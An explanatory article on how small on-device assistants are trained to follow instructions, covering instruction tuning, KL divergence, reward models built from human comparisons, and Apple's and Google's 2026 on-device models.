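# How human feedback trains small on-device assistants to follow instructions

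## What an on-device assistant is and what it means for it to follow instructions

An on-device assistant is a language model that runs on the user's own phone or computer instead of on a company's servers. It summarises messages, proofreads and rewrites text, answers questions and operates apps on request. Running locally keeps the user's text on the device and lets the assistant work without a connection. It also means that the model has to fit a phone's memory, battery and processor, and so the models that do this work in 2026 use roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.)

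Developers first train an on-device assistant's model to predict text. This teaches it grammar and a good deal about the world, but doesn't train it to do what a user asks. Two further kinds of training do that. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it then shifts towards the answers that people prefer. Most of these people are raters whom the developer pays to compare answers. At Apple, at least, they are not the phones' owners, since Apple states in its overview of the third generation of its models that it does not train on users' private data or interactions.

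### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model that has only been trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A small program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose a user gives the base model the text "Summarise this email in one sentence", followed by an email in which a colleague moves Tuesday's meeting to Thursday. The model continues the text as a document. Some documents with such a request and an email are worksheets in office English, where the next line is often another exercise ("Now write a polite reply of no more than 50 words"). Others are mail threads, where a signature and a second email come next. Some do continue with a summary. Suppose, with invented figures,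 that the model gives a probability of 0.40 to more email, 0.35 to another exercise, 0.15 to a summary and 0.10 to everything else. About one run in seven then produces the summary the user wanted, but the model isn't obeying the request in that run, because the same process produced the other six.

A user can get a summary from a base model more reliably by typing "One-sentence summary:" under the email, which makes a summary by far the most likely continuation. People often prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's large base model of 2020, this way. Instruction tuning changes the model's weights to have the same effect, so the request alone is enough. The tuned model still predicts the next token, but it assigns different probabilities.

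### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning has a word for a rule that assigns, in each situation, a probability to each possible action: a policy. A language model fits the definition. The situation is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

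If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so training that makes one answer more likely must make others less likely.

Trainers need to know how far this reshuffling has gone, because a policy that drifts too far from its starting point can lose the fluency it began with. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

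$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a one-sentence summary (A) and a rambling one (B). The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). An unchanged policy would have a divergence of 0, and one that always answered A would have a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69.

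If the reference model had given A a probability of only 0.01, moving to the same 0.9 would have produced a KL divergence of about 3.8 nats, ten times as much. Raising an answer's probability thus adds little to the KL divergence if the answer was already plausible under the reference model, and a lot if the reference model almost never gave it. The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models, so it is not a distance in the ordinary geometric sense. Swapping them in the first example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. RLHF normally puts the policy first.

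The sum can't be computed for real answers because there are too many possibilities. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ answers of 20 tokens. Trainers instead sample answers from the policy. For each token, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, then add up these logarithms over the answer. A token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference contributes ln 2. The average of these sums over many sampled answers approaches the true divergence. The sums also grow with length, so a 50-token answer that drifts by 0.1 nats per token drifts by 5 nats in total.

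### What fits on a phone

A model with 3 billion weights takes 6 GB of memory if each weight is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. That is too much for an iPhone 15 Pro, which has 8 GB for the operating system, every open app and the model together. The same model takes 1.5 GB at 4 bits per weight and 0.75 GB at 2 bits. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a previous-generation on-device model with about 3 billion parameters, which Apple trained to work with 2-bit weights.

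Besides its weights, the model has to hold intermediate results for every token of the conversation while it writes, in a store called the key-value (KV) cache. Apple's 2025 design saves memory by letting parts of the network share this cache. Its 2024 report, also titled *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes a model that saves memory by using the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens.

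A model's size also limits its speed, because the processor has to read every active weight from memory to produce each token. If a phone's memory delivers 60 GB a second, a 6 GB model can produce at most 10 tokens a second, and a 0.75 GB model at most 80. Each read also uses battery power. So the number of active parameters matters more to the user than the number stored, provided the inactive ones can be kept in less expensive storage.

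Apple built its larger on-device model around that condition. The model has 20 billion parameters, which would take 40 GB at 16 bits each and 5 GB even at 2 bits. Apple keeps the full set in flash storage and loads only part of it into working memory. Because flash is too slow for swapping weights at every token, a small block of the network processes each prompt once and selects a set of "experts", groups of weights suited to the request. These join a large shared core that stays in memory. During a long answer, the model reselects experts from time to time. This design takes up more storage. *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that certain newer iPhones need up to 14 GB of free space for Apple's AI features under iOS 27, up from 8 GB.

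### What ships in 2026

Apple's current phones and computers carry one of two language models. AFM 3 Core (AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model) has 3 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active, depending on the task. Apple (2026) announced this generation on 8 June and described it as custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models. Apple lists 14 September as the date for the public release and 26 October for more languages in its new assistant, Siri AI. Siri AI also uses server models, so a given reply may not come from the phone.

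Which model a user has depends on the hardware. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee wrote that in iOS 27.0 the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max run Core Advanced, while the iPhone 15 Pro models and other phones from the iPhone 16 onwards run Core. That reply dates from the beta period, before Apple unveiled the iPhone 18 Pro. On tablets and computers, Core Advanced requires at least 12 GB of memory and at least an M4 chip for iPads or an M3 for Macs, according to another thread there, *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*. MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) lists more expressive voices and more accurate dictation as the first uses of Core Advanced.

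Google's counterpart is Gemini Nano 4, which is based on two of the company's openly downloadable Gemma 4 models. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, the Fast version derives from Gemma 4 E2B and the Full version from E4B. The E stands for "effective". Google's *Gemma 4* describes the two models as activating an effective 2 billion and 4 billion parameters while running, which saves memory and battery. Google told Android developers that E2B is three times as fast as E4B, and that the new generation is up to four times as fast as earlier versions and uses up to 60% less battery.

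The rollout of Nano 4 is less advanced than Apple's. In late August, Li (2026) reported in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* that the first devices had launched. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists them as the four Pixel 11 models and Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip8, Z Fold8 and Z Fold8 Ultra, and it lists far more devices for the previous version. But 石井 (2026) found in *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開* that the setting for trying Nano 4 didn't reach the Pixel 11 until early November, and only as a preview for developers. So a phone on Google's list supports Nano 4, but its owner may not yet have an app that uses it.

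### From base model to assistant

Developers generally follow a standard order to turn a base model into a product, though companies vary the steps. They train the base model on a very large amount of text, then tune it on instructions paired with good answers. Next, they have the tuned model write two or more answers to the same prompt and ask raters which is better. They use many of these preference pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model. Finally, they compress the model to fit the device, often after training it to work with lower-precision weights so that it loses less quality. Apple reports this general sequence for its 2026 models, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in several stages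 and then training for low-precision weights.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip came closer to the goal. They used about 900 of these judgements to train a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a movement for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and a KL penalty to keep its writing from degrading. Their summarisers learned mostly to copy sentences from the source, which raters liked because copied sentences are seldom false. Stiennon and colleagues collected more careful comparisons for *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), and raters came to prefer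 the model's summaries of Reddit posts to those written by people. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) extended the method from summaries to whatever users asked for. The technique began with small models, several of which would fit on a phone today, and the very large assistants came later.

"RLHF" now covers more than it did in these papers. In the strict sense, it means reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. In the broad sense, it means any training on human preferences, including methods such as direct preference optimisation that train on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. Reinforcement learning on sums, where a program checks the final answer, is not RLHF in either sense because it involves no human preferences, though the two are often confused. Apple's phrase "multi-stage reinforcement learning" could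 cover human preferences, programmatic checks or both, because the company's overview does not specify the rewards.

### Two meanings of "follows instructions"

The request for a one-sentence summary sets a length that a program can check by counting sentences. IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, tests models on conditions like this one. Its roughly 500 prompts use 25 kinds of instruction, such as a minimum word count, a keyword to include or a required format. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions a model follows, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where it follows every instruction. If ten prompts carry two instructions each, and a model follows 17 of the 20 with the three failures in different prompts, its instruction-level accuracy is 85% and its prompt-level accuracy is 70%.

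A program of this kind would pass the answer "Thank you for your email," which is one sentence but useless. It would fail an accurate summary of two short sentences, which many users would accept. The second meaning of following instructions is giving the answer that people prefer. The usual measure of this is the win rate, the share of prompts on which raters choose one model's answer over another's.

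A win rate depends on how ties are counted. Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Core to the 2025 model on 45.6% of text prompts and the older model on 23.3%. The remaining 31.1% were presumably ties. The new model's win rate is 66% if those are excluded and 61% if each counts as half a win. The 45.6% figure alone could be mistaken for a loss because it is below half. For questions about images, Apple reported only the share of decided cases, a little over 61%, which is comparable to the 66% for text. A win rate also depends on the opponent and the prompts, and Apple chose both here.

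Instruction following and overall satisfaction can change by different amounts. When Apple compared its new server model with the old one, graders preferred the new model on 64.7% of prompts and the old on 8.7%. When graders scored each answer separately, instruction following improved by 21% in relative terms and overall satisfaction by 36%. Graders reward truthfulness and presentation as well as instruction following.

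For assistants that operate apps, the checkable sense of following instructions often matters more, because a malformed command fails. The developer who opened the tool-calling thread ran the same 50 tasks on two iPhones during the iOS 27 beta. Each task required the model to call a function in the app and return structured output. Core Advanced completed 49 tasks with 67 calls, while Core completed 30 with 222. One developer's test on beta software is weak evidence, and the comparison was not quite even because Core had a context window of about 4,000 tokens and Core Advanced had one of 8,000. Some of Core's runs failed because they ran out of context, but the difference in window size does not explain why Core made so many more calls. The Apple employee who replied attributed the difference to the models' distinct "personalities" and advised writing a separate prompt for each.

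## Instruction tuning: learning from example answers

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to predict the next token, just as base training does, but the developer chooses the text and scores only the model's predictions of the example answer.

### The loss for a four-token answer

For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the training program computes the loss

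$$L = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the example answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss.

Take the email that moves Tuesday's meeting to Thursday, and suppose the example answer is "Moved to Thursday" plus a special token that ends the assistant's turn. With invented probabilities, and each word counted as one token, the loss works out as follows:

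| Token | Probability before training | Loss before | Probability after training | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Thursday | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| (end of turn) | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Average | | 1.18 | | 0.22 |

The probability of the whole answer rises from 0.009 to 0.41.

At each position, training raises the raw score of the example's token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's current probability. It lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. At the start of training, $1-p$ is 0.90 for the end-of-turn token and only 0.10 for "to", so early training most strongly raises the scores of tokens that the base model did not expect.

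The prompt's tokens supply context but do not count toward the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the software labels them −100 so that the loss skips them. Without this mask, if a 300-token email had a four-token answer, about 99% of the tokens counted in the loss would train the model to write emails. Masking the whole prompt is standard but may not be the best setting. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes separate weights for prompt and answer tokens. It argues that ignoring prompt tokens may leave a model weak on unfamiliar prompts, and that giving answer tokens full weight may overfit it to common response patterns.

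### Chat templates and the end of a turn

A language model receives text as a single sequence of tokens, so developers use a chat template to separate the user's words from the assistant's. The template is a fixed pattern of special tokens around each message. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's. The software on the phone wraps each request in the same pattern before passing it to the model. In a longer conversation, the earlier turns become part of the prompt.

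The phone stops generating when the model produces the end-of-turn token, so the model has to learn when to produce it. In the example above, the untrained model gives that token a probability of 0.10 after "Thursday", so nine times in ten it would keep writing, perhaps inventing a reply from the user. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a new token for this purpose because the base model's existing end-of-document token might have carried over other meanings from pretraining.

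Apple uses a similar method for apps that need structured output. According to the 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple's developer framework adds a description of the required format to the prompt, and the company trained the model on a special dataset of such descriptions. The framework also blocks tokens that would break the format, so correct formatting does not depend on training alone.

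### Where the examples come from

Apple used a mix of human and machine-made examples for its first on-device model, according to the 2024 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. The human examples were dialogues that Apple selected for helpfulness, harmlessness, presentation and accuracy, and to cover the tasks its features perform.

In mathematics, good demonstrations require expert writers, so Apple had its own models generate problems and solutions. The models rephrased a set of seed problems, made harder and more varied versions, and reversed some. For example, a reversed problem might ask how many £1.50 pens £9 will buy, instead of how much six pens cost. Language models then checked that the new problems made sense and had solutions. The models wrote several step-by-step solutions to each problem, and Apple filtered these by comparing the final answer with the known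 one or, where that was not possible, by having a language model judge the solution. Apple observed that on short problems, correct answers usually came with correct steps, though wrong steps can also lead to a correct answer.

For code, Apple started from 71 programming topics. The model wrote interview-style questions on them, along with several solutions to each question and a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code produces the expected output). Apple ran every solution to a question against all of its tests and kept the one that passed the most. After filtering these solutions again by the number of tests passed, Apple had 12,000 sets of question, tests and solution. The same model wrote the tests and the solutions, so a wrong solution could still pass if both were based on the same misreading of the question.

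Tool use needed more human work. Synthetic examples taught the model to call a single tool, and human annotators supplied the cases with several tools or steps. Apple made choosing the right tool harder by adding similar but wrong tools to the list, and included examples meant to stop the model from calling tools unnecessarily. For the 2025 model, annotators watched a model operate real tools. When it made a mistake, they could rewind to that step, correct it and let the model continue. The corrected run became a training example, and the abandoned attempts stayed in the dataset as side branches.

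To decide how much of each kind of data to use, Apple then trained models with one component's share slightly raised or lowered and measured the change on a set of benchmarks, repeating this for each component. Suppose mathematics makes up 30% of the mixture. If raising its share to 35% adds 0.4 points to the average score and lowering it to 25% reduces the score by 0.6, mathematics should get a larger share. If changing another component's share in either direction doesn't affect the score, Apple can drop that component. Ten components require 20 training runs per round, which take far less compute with a small model than with a large one. The procedure can miss components that help only in combination, and it finds the best mixture only for the chosen benchmarks.

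### Form or skill

Researchers disagree about what a model learns from example answers, and therefore about how many it needs. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when answering users. If they are right, a small set of good examples should be enough.

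LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 750 of them from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Raters compared it with other assistants on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA or called a tie in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to sixteen times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers, but filtering the data for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale.

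Some newer results on small models fit this view. A dataset that made up 0.4% of the multilingual examples enabled Apple's 2025 models to answer in a different language from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that a few examples of the right structure were enough to prepare the roughly 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2-1B for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model did much better after 16 passes over 3,200 worked solutions than after one pass over 51,200. Both runs made the same number of training updates, so the result supports using fewer examples but not doing less training.

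Most of the evidence against the hypothesis comes from tests of specific skills. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples each of a single task. The specialised copies were far better at mathematics and at questions that require several steps. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* cites 2024 work in which formatting and style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve with more. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) found that models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters improved steadily as the amount of selected training data increased.

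In its 2024 report, Apple agrees with Zhou and colleagues that the quality of demonstrations matters more than their quantity, but it makes an exception for smaller models. These improved greatly when Apple trained them on larger models' answers to more prompts. Apple trained its final on-device model on more than a million such answers.

*Revealing the Power of Post-Training for Small Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Rang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compares tuning Huawei's openPangu Embedded-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model for edge devices, on short answers alone with tuning it first on worked reasoning and then on short answers. Adding the reasoning stage raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 46.6% to 56.2%. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, hardly changed (56.2% to 56.4%). The score on DROP, a test of reading comprehension with arithmetic,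 fell from 55.8 to 28.7, and the average over 11 benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The two-stage model also saw more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order. Still, a nearly ten-point gain in mathematics with almost no change in instruction following suggests that the model learned more than a format.

The dispute is partly about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the term with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that adapts a base model to a task. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. That supports the idea that the base model already had much of the ability, but finding a short program may still take many examples. The experiments also measured different things. LIMA's raters judged general helpfulness, which depends heavily on tone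 and layout, while the critics counted correct answers. A few hundred good examples can probably teach a phone-sized model to reply like an assistant. Mathematics and tool use take many more, and a small base model has fewer latent skills to draw out.

### Facts the model does not know

Some of the facts in example answers will be new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how such facts affect PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used short questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is or whom someone married. To test what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question. They called a fact "highly known" if the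 most likely answer was right every time, "maybe known" if it was right only some of the time, "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right, and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong.

The researchers then trained copies of the model on sets of 6,142 examples with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on questions about other facts. The training data contained no answers to the test questions, so a copy with a lower score was making worse use of what the base model had learned.

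The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best score on a development set, after 5 to 10 passes, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had memorised them all. A copy trained only on unknown facts dropped from 37.5% to 25.8% accuracy between those two points. On test questions about highly known facts, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A copy trained on maybe-known facts barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.2%. Across all the mixtures, a straight line described the results well:

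$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of the dataset. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the dataset is associated with a loss of about 0.8 points. Performance also fell on kinds of fact that were absent from the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the questions in the dataset were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8% with early stopping. But the model answered only 58.7% of questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell from 43% to about 36%. The share it got wrong fell much further, from 57% to about 22%, which is a good tradeoff for an assistant whose users can look things up.

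The same problem appeared in later experiments on phone-sized models. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented biographies and first taught some of them to Qwen2.5-1.5B, then trained it on questions in which one kind of fact, such as people's university subjects, was entirely new. Its accuracy on facts of that kind that it already knew fell by more than half. Even a small amount of new material did serious harm if the training included no familiar facts of the same kind. Adding a little known material late in training repaired much of the damage.

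Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained the same model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below where it started. The Alpaca result is probably closer to what a developer would see.

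The cause is less certain than the effect. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns to answer without grounds because every example rewards an answer. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to interference between similar facts. They taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Training on names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while training on random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. Both should have taught the model to guess, so guessing alone would not explain the difference. The "I don't know" result is consistent with both explanations, because that change removes the new facts as well as the reward for guessing.

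To fix this, they penalised the KL divergence between a frozen early copy of the model and the model in training. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The penalty resembles the one in RLHF, except that the frozen copy comes first in the divergence. A developer who doesn't need the model to learn new facts can instead filter them out or stop training early. Apple also limits its exposure by advising app developers that its 3-billion-parameter model is not designed as a chatbot for general world knowledge.

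### One right answer and no wrong ones

In the four-token example, "Rescheduled" would have begun an equally good summary. Training still lowers its score, and by more than it lowers the score of a nonsense word, because the decrease is proportional to the probability the model gives each word. Over many varied examples these changes partly cancel out, and the model approaches the mix of answers that the example writers would give. That mix includes their weaker answers, and training treats every token in those as correct too.

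The loss also isn't weighted by how much each token matters to the user. Before training, "Moved" contributes 1.61 to the loss and "Thursday" only 0.69, even though the wrong day would make the summary useless and a different verb would not. So a lower loss doesn't reliably mean a better assistant. As LIMA trained, it got worse at predicting held-out answers, but the answers it generated got higher ratings from ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues chose among saved versions of the model by hand.

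This loss does not use bad answers. Apple's tool-use data records plausible mistakes in side branches, but imitating the corrected run does not teach the model to avoid them. Apple reported in 2024 that methods using negative examples did more for reasoning skills such as mathematics, while training on the best of several sampled answers, a form of imitation, was more effective for instruction following and writing.

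Small models seem to gain from further training that compares answers. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Instruction Following and Math Reasoning*, reported a win rate of 0.495 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model after SFT and 0.605 after training on preference pairs. They used only 200 prompts, and a reward model scored the answers. Apple has stronger evidence from human graders. In the multilingual work on its 2025 models, versions with RLHF beat those with SFT alone by 16 to 9, or in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner.

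## The reward model: turning human comparisons into a score

Preference pairs make use of the bad answers that instruction tuning must leave out, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer the assistant writes during training. In a run NVIDIA describes in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 prompts at every step for about 800 steps, or about 820,000 answers in total. That is far too many for people to judge. NVIDIA instead trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs and used its scores.

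### Why raters compare answers

Raters who score summaries out of ten use the scale differently. Suppose a strict rater would give summary A a 6 and summary B a 4, while a lenient rater would give them a 9 and a 7. Both prefer A by two points, but if the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, B comes out ahead by 7 to 6. Having one person compare both summaries avoids this problem because that person's strictness applies equally to each.

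In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons because their labels came from both people and language models, and they thought it impractical to hold all of them to a shared standard. They acknowledged that scoring answers one at a time had worked better in other research.

A comparison shows which of two answers a rater prefers, but not by how much or whether the preferred answer is any good. Apple's raters therefore also state how much better the preferred answer is and grade each answer separately on a few coarse scales.

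### From choices to rewards

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual method for turning comparisons into scores in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their model gives each item a hidden strength $p > 0$. The chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

An item twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three. A neural network's output can be negative, though, and a strength can't. Developers therefore write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward and can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

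$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability.

For example, the reward model might score two summaries of the email about Tuesday's meeting. Summary A, "The meeting moves from Tuesday to Thursday", gets a reward of 1.2. Summary B, "Your colleague has written about a change to the meeting", gets 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the model predicts that about seven raters in ten would choose A. Equal rewards would give 0.50, and a difference of 2 would give 0.88.

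*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula from a different starting point. Suppose raters perceive each answer's quality with some random error and choose the answer that seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) with a scale of 1, the chance of choosing A is exactly $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. Doubling both the errors and the rewards would leave every probability unchanged, so the scale is a convention and rewards have no natural unit.

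To train the reward model, developers minimise the negative log-probability of the raters' choices. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater chose summary A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater chose B. Training shifts the score gap toward the chosen answer in proportion to the probability the model gave the other one. That probability is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 0.69 if the rater chose B, so unexpected choices change the model most.

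This loss depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding 100 to both summaries' rewards gives 101.2 and 100.4, and the prediction is still 0.69. The added amount could also differ from prompt to prompt, because raters never compare answers to different prompts. A reward of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and a summary with that reward isn't necessarily better than a poem with 0.3. This causes few problems in reinforcement learning, which can compare each answer with others to the same prompt.

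Chess organisations rate players with a closely related method, but *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a chess league has few players and many games, whereas a preference dataset has about as many answers as comparisons. One result is not enough to rate a player, but a reward model can score an answer that appears in a single comparison, or in none, because it works from the text and can draw on comparisons of similar answers. The paper also likens using one scale for every kind of prompt to rating chess, Go and poker players together.

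### Apple's four strengths of preference

The plain loss treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Apple's raters label the preferred answer as significantly, slightly or negligibly better, or simply as better, and the 2024 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* gives each label a target probability $p$. Writing $d$ for the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers, Apple's soft-label loss is

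$$L_{\text{ranking}} = -p \ln \sigma(d) - (1-p) \ln \sigma(-d)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$, which means a gap of $d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The last column below shows $p - \sigma(0.8)$, which is how strongly training pushes on a gap of 0.8, like the one between the two summaries. When the value is negative, training narrows the gap.

| Rater's label | Target probability | Ideal reward gap | Push on a gap of 0.8 |
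|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | +0.26 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | +0.16 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | +0.06 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | −0.04 |

Under the plain loss, the push would be +0.31 for all four labels. The plain loss always has a target of 1, which no finite gap can reach, so only conflicting labels on similar pairs stop the gap from growing. Apple's loss stops widening the gap once the gap matches the target for the rater's stated strength of preference. However, Apple chose the four targets rather than measuring how often raters agree.

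The lowest target also lets Apple use near-ties, which the Bradley–Terry model has no category for. NVIDIA cut one of its datasets from 40,000 pairs to 36,000 by removing those that raters had marked as about equal. Apple can keep such pairs as "negligibly better" and train towards a small gap.

Meta used strength of preference differently in Llama 2, with a margin loss:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln \sigma(d - m)$$

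The margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. A margin of 1 raises the push on a score gap of 0.8 from 0.31 to 0.55. At a gap of 4, the margin loss still widens the gap, but with a push of only 0.05, so the margin acts as a soft minimum. Apple's soft label instead sets a target that the gap can overshoot. For a "slightly better" pair, Apple's loss would narrow the same gap of 4 with a push of 0.23. Apple reports that its loss worked better than Llama 2's but gives no figures.

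### One head for the score, four for the grades

A reward model starts as a language model, often one already instruction-tuned. For each token, the network's final layer produces a list of numbers called an embedding. In this type of language model, an embedding depends only on its token and the ones before it, so only the last token's embedding can reflect the whole answer. Apple feeds this embedding to a "head", which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the reward. If the reward model were as wide as Apple's 2024 on-device model, whose embeddings have 3,072 numbers, the head would need only about 3,072 weights, while the rest of the network would have billions.

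Apple attaches four more heads, each a small network, to the same embedding. They predict the grades that raters gave each answer separately. For instruction following, truthfulness and harmlessness, the grades are major issue, minor issue and no issue. For verbosity, they are too verbose, too short and just right. The loss for each grade is its negative log-probability, as for a token in instruction tuning. Two answers with four grades each add eight such terms, and Apple weights their sum by a constant $\lambda$:

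$$L = L_{\text{ranking}} + \lambda L_{\text{grades}}$$

The grades affect the reward only indirectly, as regularisation that constrains what the network learns while it trains on its main task. All five heads use the same embedding, so it has to carry information about whether an answer is truthful or too long, as well as which answer won. The grades also add information to each pair. A preference label has eight possible values (two answers and four strengths) and can carry up to 3 bits, while eight grades with three options each can carry up to 12.7 bits. Apple found that adding the grades made the reward model more accurate, and it kept this design in 2025, when it added comparisons of answers about images.

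The reward model gives each response a single score, so a fluent summary with a small error can outscore a clumsy but accurate one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy as one remedy.

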